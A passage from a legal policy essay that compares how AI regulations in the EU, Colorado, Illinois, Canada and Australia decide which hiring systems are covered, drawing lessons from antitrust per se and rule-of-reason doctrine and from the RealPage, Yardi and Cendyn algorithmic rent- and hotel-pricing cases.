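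The bill's exclusions are similar to the EU's. It excludes narrow procedural tasks, scheduling, fraud prevention and customer service triage. It also excludes software that summarises or organises information for a person, as long as the software does not produce a score, ranking or other inference that materially influences the decision. The exclusion for summaries is risky in hiring, because an AI-written summary that leaves out an applicant's best project can do as much damage as a low score, and the recruiter has less reason to be suspicious of it. A regulator could argue that choosing what to leave out involves an inference about the applicant, but the employer could reasonably argue that it only used a summary.

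Colorado also has an exclusion for chatbots, which the EU's draft treats less generously. A system that answers questions in ordinary language is exempt if its usage policy prohibits using its content in consequential decisions and nobody has marketed, configured or intended it for such decisions. An employer who sets up a chatbot to score applicants therefore brings it back within the law.

Once the employer meets the trigger, its duties grow as outcomes become known. It cannot know whom it will reject when it gives notice, so all 10,000 applicants need to be able to see the notice. A prominent public posting or link is enough. The explanation and the offer of human review go only to the 8,300 rejected applicants, who can also ask for details such as the system's name and the kinds of personal data it used, and seek correction of inaccurate data.

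"Adverse outcome" includes bad terms as well as refusals. A salary offer could qualify if it was materially worse than the offers made to similar candidates and was likely to limit access to the job. The employer will find this part of the definition harder to apply than a count of rejections, because it requires comparing offers across candidates.

The human reviewer must have training, the power to override the decision and enough information to understand the output. The reviewer must also consider the relevant primary evidence and be someone who "does not default to the system output". California's privacy rules don't apply when a recruiter who meets a similar standard is involved in the decision. In Colorado, a rejected applicant can ask for a review by such a person.

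Developers have a different trigger. A company that sells a hiring model must provide documentation only for the uses it marketed, configured, contracted or licensed the system for, since it cannot observe how much attention each customer's recruiters pay to the scores. This is sensible drafting because each party is responsible only for what it can judge, which is purpose for the vendor and influence for the employer.

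The new law dropped the 2024 Act's duty to report discrimination along with its impact assessments. Under the Act, a deployer that discovered its system had caused algorithmic discrimination would have had 90 days to tell the attorney general. That duty depended on a group effect, and it would have worked only because other duties made the deployer look for one. Keeping the reporting duty without the assessments would have given employers a reason not to check.

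### Group effects and graded impact

Illinois's House Bill 3773, which took effect in January 2026, comes closest to a pure test of group effect. It bans employers from using AI that has the effect of discriminating, regardless of the recruiter, the vendor's intentions or how much weight the score carried. The hiring employer could breach it without anyone wanting to disadvantage women. The bill also bans employers from using zip codes as a proxy for protected groups, a simpler rule about the model's inputs.

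But the Illinois bill sets no numerical threshold for discriminatory effect and does not require employers to test for such an effect. To detect it, someone has to suspect a pattern and obtain data from many applications. The duty to give notice helps a little, because applicants at least learn that the employer uses AI. An employer that never calculates the two pass rates may break the law for years without it or its applicants knowing.

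Canada's federal government grades a system's likely impact before launch. The Treasury Board's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, issued in 2019, applies to federal departments and has covered their internal services since 2023. A department completes a questionnaire, and the score places the system at one of four levels, from Level I, where the likely impact is slight, brief and reversible, to Level IV, where it is very severe and irreversible.

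The duties increase with the level. A department may let the system decide without a person at Levels I and II, but a person must make the final decision at Levels III and IV. In Canada, the likely effect therefore determines whether a human is needed, whereas the first test under European data protection law is whether a human is absent, and the second is the effect.

With grading, a small change in the facts can add some duties at any of three thresholds, rather than every duty at a single one. The department answers the questions about its own project, and good safeguards can reduce its score by 15%, so a system that starts just inside Level III can drop to Level II and lose the requirement for a human decision. That reduction is reasonable if the safeguards work, but the questionnaire records what the department plans to do. It also includes questions about design and automation as well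 as consequences, so the result is an informed forecast based partly on the system's form. Publishing it gives outsiders a chance to object.

Australia has chosen a broad trigger with a light duty. Amendments that Parliament passed in 2024, due to take effect on 10 December 2026, cover an organisation that arranges for a computer program to make a decision, or to do something "substantially and directly related" to making one. They apply only if the program uses personal information and the decision could reasonably be expected to significantly affect someone's rights or interests. Benefits count as well as harms, so the organisation does not have to predict who will be better or worse off.

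The organisation must describe in its privacy policy the kinds of decisions and personal information involved, but it does not have to write to each person. The duty covers any "computer program", so a simple formula is treated like a language model. A trigger this wide would be hard to defend if it led to an annual audit, but here a false positive only adds a few paragraphs to a website. The benefit may be equally small, because few job applicants read privacy policies.

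### Regulating conduct instead of definitions

Some legal scholars think legislators should stop trying to define the technology. Bryan Casey and Mark Lemley make the best-known version of this argument in *You Might Be a Robot* (2020). They point out that definitions of robots or AI systems usually cover too much or too little, and that the technology changes faster than statutes do. People and machines are also hard to separate when people follow machine-like instructions or do hidden work behind an automated service. They conclude that lawmakers should, where possible, regulate behaviour, or in their phrase, "verbs, not nouns".

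Suppose the employer replaces its hiring model with contractors who apply the same scoring formula by hand. The applicants get the same scores and rejections, but a law about AI may no longer apply. A law against discriminatory selection would apply before and after the change, and nobody would need to decide what counts as AI.

Casey and Lemley accept that the law sometimes has to distinguish machines from people. When it does, they would prefer courts to decide case by case, using practical criteria. If a written definition is unavoidable, they want regulators to write it and keep it temporary.

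Their advice suits bans and liability better than oversight duties. A ban on discrimination can be enforced after someone discriminates, but a duty to keep records has to apply earlier, because if the employer didn't save the scores, nobody can reconstruct them when an applicant complains two years later. The employer has to know that it owes the duty before there is any bad behaviour to regulate. Court decisions in individual cases come too late for this, and rejected applicants rarely have enough information to bring a case.

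A defender of Casey and Lemley could answer that anyone who selects applicants, with or without software, should have to keep records. That would be consistent, and it may even be right for records, but it makes less sense for other duties. A recruiter working without software has no training data to document, and a notice that software will judge an application is useful only if software will do so.

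A purpose-based trigger already fits much of their advice, since it relies on verbs such as "recruit" and "select". Their criticism applies more strongly to laws that depend on a technical description of the system. A drafter can define the activity carefully and keep the description of the technology broad, as Australia did. This brings more harmless software under the law, which is tolerable if the duty is easy to meet.

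### The hiring employer under each text

The last column of the table covers the employer whose recruiter reads every application and often overrules the model. This employer gained most from the human-involvement triggers. The Canadian row assumes the employer is a federal department.

| Trigger | What decides coverage | When the employer can tell | Does it cover the employer with a careful recruiter? |
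| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act, Annex III | Intended use | Before buying the model | Yes |
| Colorado 2024 (never applied) | Whether the output assists and could alter a decision | Before use, in most cases | Yes |
| Colorado 2026, notice | Influence on the decision | In a trial, or sooner if any score counts | Yes, unless the scores make no real difference |
| Colorado 2026, explanation and review | Influence and an adverse outcome | When it rejects someone | Yes, for rejected applicants |
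| Illinois, notice | Use of AI in hiring | Before use | Yes |
| Illinois, ban | Discriminatory effect | After many decisions | Only if the effect exists |
| Canada | Forecast impact | Before launch | Yes, with duties that depend on the level |
| Australia | The program's part in the decision, and the decision's likely significance | Before use | Very probably |

If the employer moves the same model to sorting customer complaints, most of these triggers no longer apply. Annex III has no entry for that use, Colorado expressly excludes customer service triage, and the Illinois bill is about employment. Australia's duty could still apply if the complaints concerned something important, such as access to a significant service.

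If the model instead stayed in hiring and retraining closed the gap between men and women, the employer would no longer breach the Illinois ban. It would still owe notice in Illinois and Colorado, and the model would still be high-risk in the EU. Among these texts, only the Illinois ban clearly distinguishes the repaired model from the faulty one, and Illinois does not require anyone to compare the two.

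## How antitrust chose between per se rules and effects tests

American judges have been choosing between tests of form and tests of effect since 1890, when Congress passed the Sherman Act, the country's main antitrust statute. Section 1 bans every contract "in restraint of trade". Read literally, that would ban ordinary contracts, because a baker who promises Tuesday's bread to one café can't sell it to another. Courts therefore ban only unreasonable restraints. They treat some types of conduct as unreasonable without examining the effects, and examine the effects of the rest. They have moved several types from one treatment to the other, and their reasons for doing so are useful to anyone drafting an AI law.

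### Illegal by type

The leading case on price fixing is the US Supreme Court's *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil Co* (1940). Independent refiners in the Midwest were selling surplus gasoline cheaply, partly because they had nowhere to store it. The major oil companies agreed to buy this "distress" gasoline, and prices rose. When the government prosecuted, the companies argued they had only corrected destructive price-cutting. The Court reinstated their convictions. It held that agreements to fix prices are unlawful per se, and that the "competitive abuses or evils" they were meant to cure are no defence.

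The companies also could not defend their prices as reasonable. In 1927 the Court had explained that a price that is reasonable today may be unreasonable next year, so a judge who approved one would have to keep checking it.

The US Supreme Court, in *Northern Pacific Railway Co. v. United States* (1958), gave the fullest early defence of per se rules. Northern Pacific had sold or leased several million acres on condition that the buyers and tenants ship their goods on its trains, unless a competitor offered better terms. The Court condemned these clauses as tying, or selling one product only to customers who also take another. Justice Black explained that some practices harm competition so regularly, and have so little benefit, that courts conclusively presume them unreasonable. Businesses then know what they may not do, and courts avoid long investigations into the history of an industry.

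Under a conclusive presumption, defendants can deny the conduct but can't argue that it was harmless. The tying rule still left some room for effects, because it applied only if the seller had enough economic power over the first product, here land, to restrain competition appreciably in the second.

### Weighing effects in three steps

Courts use the rule of reason unless they have a good reason to use a per se rule. The US Supreme Court, in *Leegin Creative Leather Products, Inc. v. PSKS, Inc* (2007), listed what a judge or jury should consider: the business concerned, the restraint's history, nature and effect, and whether the firms have market power. A list like this gives a trial judge little idea where to start. Courts now deal with that by shifting the burden of proof back and forth, in the order that the Supreme Court set out in *Ohio v. American Express* (2018):

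1. The plaintiff must prove that the restraint substantially harms competition in a relevant market, to the detriment of consumers.
2. If the plaintiff does so, the defendant must show a pro-competitive reason for the restraint.
3. If the defendant does so, the plaintiff must show that a less harmful restraint could reasonably have achieved the same benefit.

Most plaintiffs fail at the first step, as the federal government and several states did in their case against American Express. The company generally charged shops higher fees than its rivals did, and its contracts forbade shops from steering customers towards cards with lower fees. The plaintiffs showed that American Express had repeatedly raised its fees, but five of the nine justices found this insufficient. They reasoned that a card network serves shops and cardholders in a single transaction, so the plaintiffs had to prove harm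 to both groups taken together. Higher fees for shops, in their view, might have paid for better rewards for cardholders. The four dissenters thought the fee increases were direct evidence of harm.

The justices disagreed mainly about which effects should count, and someone has to settle that before an effects test can begin. A regulator examining a hiring model, for example, would need to decide whether to compare how men and women fare at the model's shortlist or at the employer's hiring decision.

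American employment law already uses similar steps. Under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, an applicant can show that a selection practice disadvantages a protected group. The employer must then show that the practice is job-related and necessary for the business. The applicant can still win by identifying a less discriminatory alternative that the employer refused to adopt. But this is a test of liability, and an employer can't easily run it in advance to find out whether it must notify anyone.

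### From Schwinn to Leegin

Agreements between competitors, such as the oil companies in *Socony*, are horizontal. Vertical restraints are agreements between firms at different stages of supply, such as a manufacturer and a shop. Courts found these much harder to classify.

In *United States v. Arnold, Schwinn & Co.* (1967), the Supreme Court considered a bicycle maker that confined its wholesalers to assigned territories and its bicycles to approved shops. The Court made the legal test depend on who owned the bicycles. A limit on where a wholesaler could sell them was illegal per se if the wholesaler had bought them from Schwinn, but it came under the rule of reason if Schwinn still owned them and the wholesaler was only its agent. The justices relied on an old common-law principle that sellers cannot control goods after parting with them.

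The *Schwinn* test was based on legal form and was easy to apply, because the sales documents showed who owned the goods. But ownership had little to do with competition. A customer would have found the same shops and much the same prices whoever owned the goods, and a manufacturer could change its legal position by rewriting its contracts. Four years earlier, the Court had declined to adopt a per se rule for such restraints because it was uncertain about their effects.

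The Court overruled *Schwinn* ten years later, in *Continental T.V. v. GTE Sylvania* (1977). Sylvania, a television maker with 1% to 2% of national sales, had begun limiting the number of shops in each area and requiring each to sell only from an approved location. Its share rose to about 5% within three years. A San Francisco retailer moved some sets to an unapproved shop in Sacramento, lost its franchise and sued.

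The justices explained that such limits reduce competition among shops selling the same brand but can strengthen the brand against its rivals. A shop is more willing to pay for advertising and repairs if a neighbour can't benefit from both while undercutting it. This argument applies equally whether the manufacturer or the shop owns the televisions. The justices therefore concluded that any departure from the rule of reason must rest on "demonstrable economic effect" rather than on "formalistic line drawing".

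That left minimum resale prices, which had been illegal per se since the *Dr. Miles* decision of 1911. Leegin made belts and accessories under the Brighton name and refused to supply retailers that discounted them. Kay's Kloset, a clothing store in Lewisville, Texas, had once earned 40% to 50% of its profits from Brighton. When it marked the whole line down by 20%, Leegin stopped supplying it, and the store's owner sued. Because a per se rule applied, the trial judge refused to hear Leegin's economic expert. The jury awarded $1.2 million, and the judge tripled that and added costs, bringing the total to nearly $4 million.

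The US Supreme Court overruled *Dr. Miles* 5–4. The majority held that a per se rule is appropriate only after courts have had "considerable experience" with a type of restraint and can predict with confidence that it would fail under the rule of reason in all or almost all cases. Minimum prices did not meet this test. They can help a cartel detect price-cutting or protect inefficient shops from cheaper competitors, but they can also persuade shops to stock an unknown brand or spend money on service.

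The owner of Kay's Kloset argued that a per se rule was at least convenient. The majority accepted that such rules may reduce administrative costs, but held that these savings alone could not justify one. It warned that a per se rule can raise the total cost of antitrust by prohibiting useful conduct, citing Frank Easterbrook, a judge and scholar who had written about the costs of legal errors.

Justice Breyer's dissent is the best short argument for keeping an imperfect bright-line rule. He agreed that minimum prices "sometimes" help consumers, but thought courts could "not very easily" pick out the cases where they do. He argued that law is an administrative system whose effects depend on what judges, juries and lawyers do with its rules. He expected a test based on market power to invite long arguments between experts, in what were likely to be many cases involving only private parties.

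Breyer also had evidence of harm. Until 1975, federal law let states permit minimum resale prices, and 36 of them did. The Department of Justice compared prices in those states with prices in the other 14 and argued that the practice had raised prices by 19% to 27%. The majority replied that higher prices fit both theories, since better service costs money. That is a fair criticism, because distinguishing the theories would also require knowing what happened to sales. Customers who valued the extra service should have kept buying.

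The majority had the better argument that minimum prices are not almost always harmful, since even Breyer did not think they were. But Breyer's questions are more useful to someone drafting AI rules, who usually has to deal with systems that are sometimes harmful, where the harmful cases are hard to tell from the harmless ones.

### Deciding what the conduct is

Under a per se rule, a court doesn't have to consider the effects of the conduct, but it still has to decide whether the conduct is of the forbidden type. Much depended on that decision in *Broadcast Music v. CBS* (1979). BMI and ASCAP each sold blanket licences that let a broadcaster use any song in their catalogue for one fee. The television network CBS argued that this was price fixing, and it literally was, because thousands of competing composers had let a joint organisation set one price for their work.

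The Supreme Court refused to apply the label so literally. It asked whether the practice, on its face, would always or almost always restrict competition, or was designed to make the market more efficient. A broadcaster could hardly negotiate with every composer, and no composer could offer immediate access to the entire catalogue. The justices regarded the blanket licence as to some extent a different product from the songs in it. They noted that CBS remained free to deal with composers individually. The Court sent the case back for analysis under the rule of reason, and CBS eventually lost.

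Three years later, in *Arizona v. Maricopa County Medical Society* (1982), doctors who had agreed on maximum fees for insured patients made a similar argument. The Court voted four to three to apply the per se rule, partly because the doctors were still selling their separate services and had not created anything comparable to the blanket licence. In both cases, the justices had to consider effects before they could decide whether to apply the per se rule, which disregards them.

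The EU Court of Justice did much the same in the SCHUFA case, where it called a credit score a "decision" largely because doing otherwise would have left a gap in protection.

### A shorter look at effects

American courts also use an intermediate method called quick look. If a restraint is obviously likely to harm competition, the court presumes that it does, without requiring the plaintiff to define a market and measure the harm. The court doesn't ban the restraint outright, but the defendant must justify it.

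The method owes much to *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984). The NCAA, which runs American college sport, limited the number of football games that colleges could televise and controlled the price. Competitors who agree to restrict output and fix prices normally break a per se rule. But colleges can't produce a football league without agreeing on some things, so the Supreme Court let the NCAA try to justify the limits. The Court didn't require an elaborate market study first, and it ruled against the NCAA when the justifications failed.

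In *California Dental Association v. FTC* (1999), the Court restricted quick look to cases where someone with a basic knowledge of economics could see the likely harm. A dentists' association had restricted its members' advertising of discounts and quality. The restrictions looked like a way to avoid competing on price, but the association argued that they prevented misleading claims that patients couldn't check. Five justices found this argument plausible enough to require a fuller inquiry. They wrote that the methods of analysis do not fall into neat categories, and that a court should investigate as much as the circumstances require. This is sensible advice for a judge, but it makes results harder for firms to predict.

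### The European versions

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements whose "object or effect" is to restrict competition. Since 1966 the Court of Justice has treated object and effect as alternatives. If an agreement restricts competition by object, as a price cartel does, the authorities need not prove its effects. Otherwise they must compare competition under the agreement with the competition that would probably have existed without it.

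An object restriction is less absolute than an American per se offence. Authorities must consider the agreement's terms, aims and context, and firms can try to show that its benefits outweigh the harm, although they rarely succeed. The two categories also cover different conduct. EU rules still list minimum resale prices among the most serious vertical restrictions, almost two decades after *Leegin* ended the US federal per se rule against them.

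Article 102 deals with abuse by a dominant firm, and its history is closer to the American one. In *Hoffmann-La Roche* (1979), the Court of Justice judged rebates by their form, holding that a dominant firm abuses its position if it gives customers rebates for buying all or most of what they need from it. By 2009 the European Commission preferred what its page *Application of Article 102 TFEU* calls an "effects based" approach. Under its guidance that year, the Commission assessed many pricing practices by whether a competitor as efficient as the dominant firm could have survived them.

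The test works roughly as follows. Suppose a computer maker needs 100 chips, and its customers insist that 70 of them come from the dominant firm. A rival can compete only for the other 30. The dominant firm charges $10 a chip, or $9 if the computer maker buys all 100, so all 100 cost $900. Buying only 70 costs $700, so to win the sale, the rival must supply the other 30 for less than $200, or about $6.67 each. If a chip costs the dominant firm $7 to make, a rival with the same costs would lose money on every chip.

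But if the rival could compete for 40 chips, it could charge up to $7.50 each and make a profit. So the result depends on how many purchases are open to competition, which nobody can observe directly.

Estimates like this caused much of the trouble in the Intel case. In 2009 the European Commission fined Intel €1.06 billion, partly for giving computer makers rebates if they bought all or most of certain processors from it. The General Court, the EU's lower court, upheld the decision in 2014 and treated such rebates as inherently abusive. In 2017 the Court of Justice set that judgment aside. It held that if a firm offers evidence that its rebates could not exclude rivals, the Commission must examine matters such as how much of the market the rebates covered and how long they lasted.

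In 2022 the General Court annulled Intel's fine because it found errors in the Commission's economic analysis, including its estimate of how much of Dell's demand was open to competition. The Court of Justice upheld the annulment in October 2024, fifteen years after the Commission's decision.

A simpler part of the case survived, concerning Intel's payments to computer makers to delay or cancel products containing a rival's chips. The Commission imposed a new fine of about €376 million for these payments in 2023, and in December 2025 the General Court upheld the finding but reduced the fine. The Commission could defend this form-based accusation much more easily in court, though the conduct was also much less excusable.

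### The return of presumptions

By 2024 the European Commission wanted to prove less in each case. Its draft guidelines that year presumed harm from five practices, including exclusivity rebates, predatory pricing and some kinds of tying, according to White & Case's *European Commission softens its presumption-based approach in its final guidelines* (2026). The dominant firm would have had to prove that its conduct could not exclude anyone. The draft drew strong objections, including from ITIF, a technology policy think tank in Washington, whose *Comments to the European Commission Regarding Article 102* (2024) complained of a "general untethering" of liability from harm to competition and consumers.

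The European Commission adopted a milder version on 3 September 2026 in its *Guidelines on the application of Article 102*, which have applied since 10 October. Under them, the more likely a type of conduct is to distort competition in general, the less the Commission has to prove in the particular case.

The Commission still presumes that exclusive dealing, including exclusivity rebates, causes harm. A dominant firm can respond by showing, for example, that its contracts covered few customers for a short time. If that succeeds, the Commission can no longer rely on the presumption, but it can still try to prove harm from all the circumstances. When a dominant firm favours its own products over competitors', there is no presumption, and the Commission must prove harm.

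The Commission is strictest about conduct that is harmful "by its very nature", such as paying customers not to sell a rival's product or dismantling infrastructure that a rival needs. It thinks a firm could escape liability by proving that such conduct could not exclude anyone, but only in very exceptional cases. The EU courts have not decided whether a firm may use this defence at all.

The *Broadcast Music* problem also arises here. A rebate for buying 1,000 units doesn't mention exclusivity, but it amounts to exclusivity if the customer needs only 1,000. For the sake of predictability, the European Commission will in principle treat such a rebate as exclusive dealing only if there is evidence that the dominant firm intended exclusivity. This protects firms that set the threshold innocently, but evidence of intent can be expensive to find.

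In *Competing Too Well*, Abbott (2026) objects that the guidelines leave the Commission considerable room to decide when vigorous competition becomes unlawful. This is a reasonable worry about any sliding scale. Here, the courts limit the Commission's discretion somewhat, because the guidelines do not bind the courts.

### How far the comparison works for AI

Some AI triggers resemble these antitrust tests in the way they treat evidence.

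| Antitrust test | What the firm can still argue | Similar AI provision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Per se rule | That its conduct is not of the forbidden type | A system on the EU's high-risk list that profiles people is always high-risk |
| Rebuttable presumption | That the usual harm is absent in this case | Training compute above 10^25 operations creates a presumption of systemic risk |
| Rule of reason | That there is no harm, or that the benefits justify it | Illinois bans AI that has a discriminatory effect in employment |

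But antitrust tests usually determine whether conduct was illegal, whereas AI triggers usually determine who must take precautions. In the table, only the Illinois provision is a ban. A mistaken per se rule exposes firms to prosecution or triple damages and stops others from doing something useful. An employer that Colorado's law covers unnecessarily faces some extra paperwork and reviews. Duties like these should not have to wait until almost all hiring models are known to be harmful. If 10 of 100 hiring models do serious harm, that is far too few to justify banning all 100, but it may be enough to require all the employers using them to keep records.

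The stricter standard is more appropriate where a trigger leads to a prohibition. Article 22 of the GDPR is close to this case because it works as a prohibition with exceptions. Anyone who defends it by its results, rather than on grounds of dignity, should be able to show that solely automated decisions usually turn out badly.

AI regulators also lack the experience that the Supreme Court had when it decided *Socony*, fifty years after Congress passed the Sherman Act. The Court had seen many price-fixing agreements by then, whereas the main duties on hiring systems in Colorado and the EU have yet to take effect. In *Conceptual Frameworks to Guide When to Replace Competition Law with Rules*, Yoo (2024) argues that rules set in advance suit conduct that regulators know well and that is fairly uniform and slow to change. Hiring models fail at least the last condition. But Yoo also notes that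 a rule saves more on enforcement the more often it applies, and employers make hiring decisions constantly.

When antitrust judges have little experience with a practice, they usually decide each case on its facts and wait for a pattern to emerge. This approach is less attractive for AI, because until then nobody would have to keep the records that might reveal the pattern.

Recent laws on digital platforms may be a closer comparison for AI oversight, since they too impose duties in advance. Deutscher (2022), in *Reshaping Digital Competition*, describes them as a return from case-by-case analysis of effects to presumptions. Under the EU's Digital Markets Act, the Commission presumes that a platform above certain size thresholds is a "gatekeeper", which must follow a list of rules. The platform can contest the presumption, but the Commission doesn't first have to define a market or prove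 dominance. Deutscher links this approach to the view that missing a harmful practice may do more damage than antitrust lawyers usually assume. Yoo opposes the Act because most research finds that the vertical practices it restricts are neutral or beneficial. Both positions depend on how common and serious the harm is, and AI regulators know even less about that than competition authorities do.

Several antitrust lessons hold despite these differences. The objection to *Schwinn* applies to any trigger based on a formal distinction that has little to do with the harm. If a recruiter's sign-off changes no results, it matters as little to applicants as the ownership of the bicycles did to customers. *Broadcast Music* is a warning that words such as "decision", "score" and "summary" will need interpreting, so a drafter should say what each is meant to cover. A presumption is most useful when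 it puts the burden of proof on the party that has the information, as the Dutch court did with Uber.

The conditions in *Leegin* also apply to exemptions, which drafters tend to examine less carefully. A law that exempts every employer with a careful recruiter in effect treats human-reviewed hiring models as a harmless category. The employer doesn't have to prove that its own model is harmless, and a regulator can't bring the model back under the law by proving that it is harmful. By the majority's reasoning in *Leegin*, lawmakers should grant such an exemption only if long experience shows that these models are almost always harmless, and they don't have that experience.

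Rules of this kind can also keep people from discovering that the rules are wrong. Leegin's economist never testified at trial because the per se rule made the testimony irrelevant. Similarly, if an employer is exempt from keeping records and its model turns out to be biased, a regulator has no records to study. Record-keeping should therefore be one of the last duties that an exemption removes.

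## Pricing software as a test of both approaches

American judges have already faced a situation with pricing software that AI regulators will often face. The software is unfamiliar, it may do serious harm, and a person can usually reject its recommendations. Since 2023, judges have applied different tests to similar products, and state legislatures have written tests of their own.

### How a shared rent-pricing tool works

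The best-known product comes from RealPage, a Texas company whose software priced more than four million American apartments by the end of 2022. *In re RealPage* (2023), a ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Tennessee, describes how the software worked according to the renters who sued. The judge had to assume that their factual allegations were true because RealPage asked the court to dismiss the case before anyone had gathered evidence.

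A landlord gives RealPage its rents, vacancies and other private data. RealPage combines these with the same kinds of data from competing landlords, and each day its algorithm recommends a rent for each apartment. The landlord's staff accept the recommendation or override it. One student-housing landlord used a tool that accepted recommendations automatically, so staff who disagreed had to change the price by hand and justify the change in writing.

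A landlord can gain by rejecting a recommendation to raise rents. If nine out of ten landlords comply, the tenth can fill its building by charging less. According to the renters, RealPage therefore worked hard to discourage overrides. Its pricing advisers reviewed clients' decisions daily and aimed for an acceptance rate of 80% to 85%. From late 2019, RealPage also recorded which employees had asked to deviate. An executive at one landlord said that year that the users were "all technically competitors" but that the software helped them work together.

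RealPage disputes much of this and has said that landlords accept fewer than half of its recommendations. But even a fairly high rate of overrides would protect few renters. Suppose the software recommends $40 a month more than a landlord would otherwise charge. If staff accept 85% of the recommendations and charge the old rent for the other apartments, the average rent still rises by $34.

### RealPage and Yardi

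Chief Judge Waverly Crenshaw, who heard the RealPage case, found it plausible that the landlords had made an agreement with one another. The most persuasive evidence was that each had given RealPage its private data, which made commercial sense only if its competitors were doing the same. But Crenshaw declined to apply the per se rule, which would have made proof of harm unnecessary, and used the rule of reason instead.

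Clients overrode 10% to 20% of the recommendations, so Crenshaw could not find that they had completely delegated their pricing. The renters had not alleged any direct communication between landlords, and RealPage apparently had no way to expel or punish a client that refused to cooperate. Crenshaw also noted that courts hesitate to apply the per se rule to new business methods that economists have not studied. More generally, Marar (2024) writes in *Artificial Intelligence and Antitrust Law* that courts are very unlikely to apply the rule when the circumstances of a restraint are complex.

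Crenshaw did not treat the number of overrides as decisive. In a related complaint about student housing, some landlords allegedly accepted 98% to 99% of the recommendations. Crenshaw still refused to apply the per se rule, partly because nothing required the landlords to accept them.

A year later, in *Duffy v. Yardi Systems, Inc.* (2024), Judge Robert Lasnik of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington considered similar allegations about RENTmaximizer, a product made by RealPage's competitor Yardi. He applied the per se rule, which Holland & Knight (2024) described as a departure from all earlier decisions on algorithmic collusion.

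Lasnik thought that Crenshaw had confused whether landlords agreed to fix rents with how they carried out the agreement. Overrides help to answer the first question, and Yardi's clients might still win by proving that they had ignored its recommendations too often for an agreement to be likely. But once a court accepts that landlords agreed to fix rents, the agreement is illegal however they carried it out. Lasnik relied on *Socony*, the 1940 case about surplus gasoline, in which the Supreme Court had called the "machinery" of price fixing "immaterial", so the novelty of the software was no defence.

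Lasnik's reasoning is more convincing if the landlords agreed on rents, but the two judges described the agreement differently. Crenshaw found an agreement to contribute data that RealPage would use to calculate competitors' recommendations. Lasnik found an agreement both to contribute data and to charge the rents that Yardi recommended. Courts normally judge exchanges of information under the rule of reason, because some are useful, so each judge's description largely determined which test applied. The *Broadcast Music* case about blanket song licences raised the same difficulty.

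The federal government has used both approaches. In March 2024, the U.S. Department of Justice (2024) argued in a case about hotel software that algorithmic price fixing is illegal per se. When it sued RealPage that August, it instead relied on the rule of reason and challenged the sharing of information. Clifford Chance (2024) suggested that the change was strategic, perhaps in response to Crenshaw's ruling.

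### Hotels that kept their data separate

A third case, *Gibson v. Cendyn Group, LLC* (2025), concerned several hotels on the Las Vegas Strip that used Cendyn's pricing software. Three Ninth Circuit judges upheld the dismissal of a claim by hotel guests. The judges did not choose between the tests because they found that the software licences had not restrained competition among the hotels.

Much of Cendyn's software resembled RealPage's. It recommended room prices at least once a day, and a hotel could put it on "autopilot" so that the prices took effect without anyone approving them. Employees needed special permission to override a price. Cendyn advertised that clients accepted 90% of its recommendations.

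But the guests did not allege that Cendyn used one hotel's confidential data to recommend prices to another. The software drew on each hotel's own data and on competitors' public prices. The hotels had adopted it at different times over about ten years, and the guests had dropped their appeal on the claim that the hotels had agreed among themselves to follow its recommendations. The judges noted that hotels didn't have to accept the recommendations, but said that an agreement among the hotels to follow them would "undoubtedly" have been illegal.

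| Software | Did competitors' private data feed the recommendations? | Alleged acceptance | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RealPage | Yes | 80–90%, or 98–99% for some student landlords | Rule of reason |
| Yardi | Yes | Landlords adopted prices with little second-guessing | Per se rule |
| Cendyn | Not alleged | 90% | No restraint of competition |

Acceptance rates explain little of this pattern. The guests alleged about as much deference to the software as the renters had, but the hotels won, mainly because the guests did not allege shared data.

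The American Antitrust Institute's *AAI Asks En Banc Ninth Circuit to Reconsider Panel's Algorithmic Collusion Opinion* (2025) criticised the judges for requiring a causal link between the licences and a restraint on competition. The International Center for Law & Economics, which supported the hotels, argued that automating a lawful business practice does not make it unlawful. The guests took the case to the Supreme Court, which declined to hear it in April 2026, according to Law360's *Gibson, et al. v. Cendyn Group, LLC, et al*.

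People who disagree about these cases have quoted Maureen Ohlhausen, acting head of the Federal Trade Commission in 2017. The International Center quoted her remark that there is nothing inherently wrong with using mathematics and computers in business. Crenshaw quoted her analogy about "a guy named Bob". If Bob may not collect confidential pricing plans from every firm in a market and then tell them all what to charge, an algorithm probably may not either. The two remarks are consistent because in both Ohlhausen judges the software by whether a person could lawfully do the same thing.

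### Settlements and limits on data

Under a settlement the Justice Department announced in November 2025, RealPage's software may no longer use competing landlords' private data when it calculates a rent. RealPage may still train its models on such data, but only if the data are at least 12 months old, and the models may not estimate local effects for any area smaller than a state. RealPage must also remove or redesign features that limited rent reductions. The main restrictions therefore limit the information the software can use, whether or not a member of staff approves each rent.

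The age limit makes sense if the danger is that landlords will coordinate current rents. A year-old lease can help a model learn that apartments with balconies cost more, but it is of little use in predicting whether the building next door is about to offer a discount. RealPage and a regulator can also check the age of a data set far more easily than they can check whether thousands of property managers exercised independent judgement.

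The renters' own case against RealPage and many large landlords has also ended. Strupp (2026), in *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*, reports that the Tennessee court has approved the settlements. Crenshaw had postponed the final choice of test until the parties had exchanged evidence, and now will not have to make it for these renters. The question could still arise in claims by state attorneys general. Law360's *AG Fines, Not Damages Allowed After RealPage Renter Deals* describes a ruling that five of them may still seek civil fines and court orders, although the settlements bar them from bringing claims on behalf of their residents.

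By mid-October 2026, a federal judge in Washington state had largely refused to rule for Yardi without a trial and had allowed the renters to seek evidence from landlords, according to Law360's *Landlord Discovery Greenlit In Yardi Rental Rate Software Suit*. Even under the per se rule, the renters must prove that the landlords made an agreement.

Law firms have had to tell clients which software is safe. Wilson Sonsini's *Latest Ruling Relating to Pricing Software Highlights Antitrust Risks* responded to the Yardi ruling with a list of questions, including whether the vendor encourages or enforces adoption and whether the software "in fact" produces above-market prices. A client can answer the first from contracts and training materials, but the second requires an economic study. A per se rule makes that study unnecessary in theory, but a cautious client may still want one because higher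 prices are evidence that an agreement exists.

### Statutes that describe the software

In 2025, before the courts had agreed on the issue, New York passed a law covering rent software that performs a "coordinating function". Software does this if it collects information such as rents or lease dates from two or more landlords, processes it, and recommends rents or other terms. It is illegal to supply such software, or to knowingly or recklessly set rents based on its recommendations.

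New York's form-based trigger is broad. It covers public data as well as private, so software that only compared advertised rents could fall within it. San Francisco's 2024 ordinance is narrower because it covers only software that uses competitors' non-public data. New York also doesn't exempt a vendor whose clients are free to reject its advice. Its legislators avoided the argument about whether a 15% override rate is meaningful, but they also covered software that may never have raised anyone's rent.

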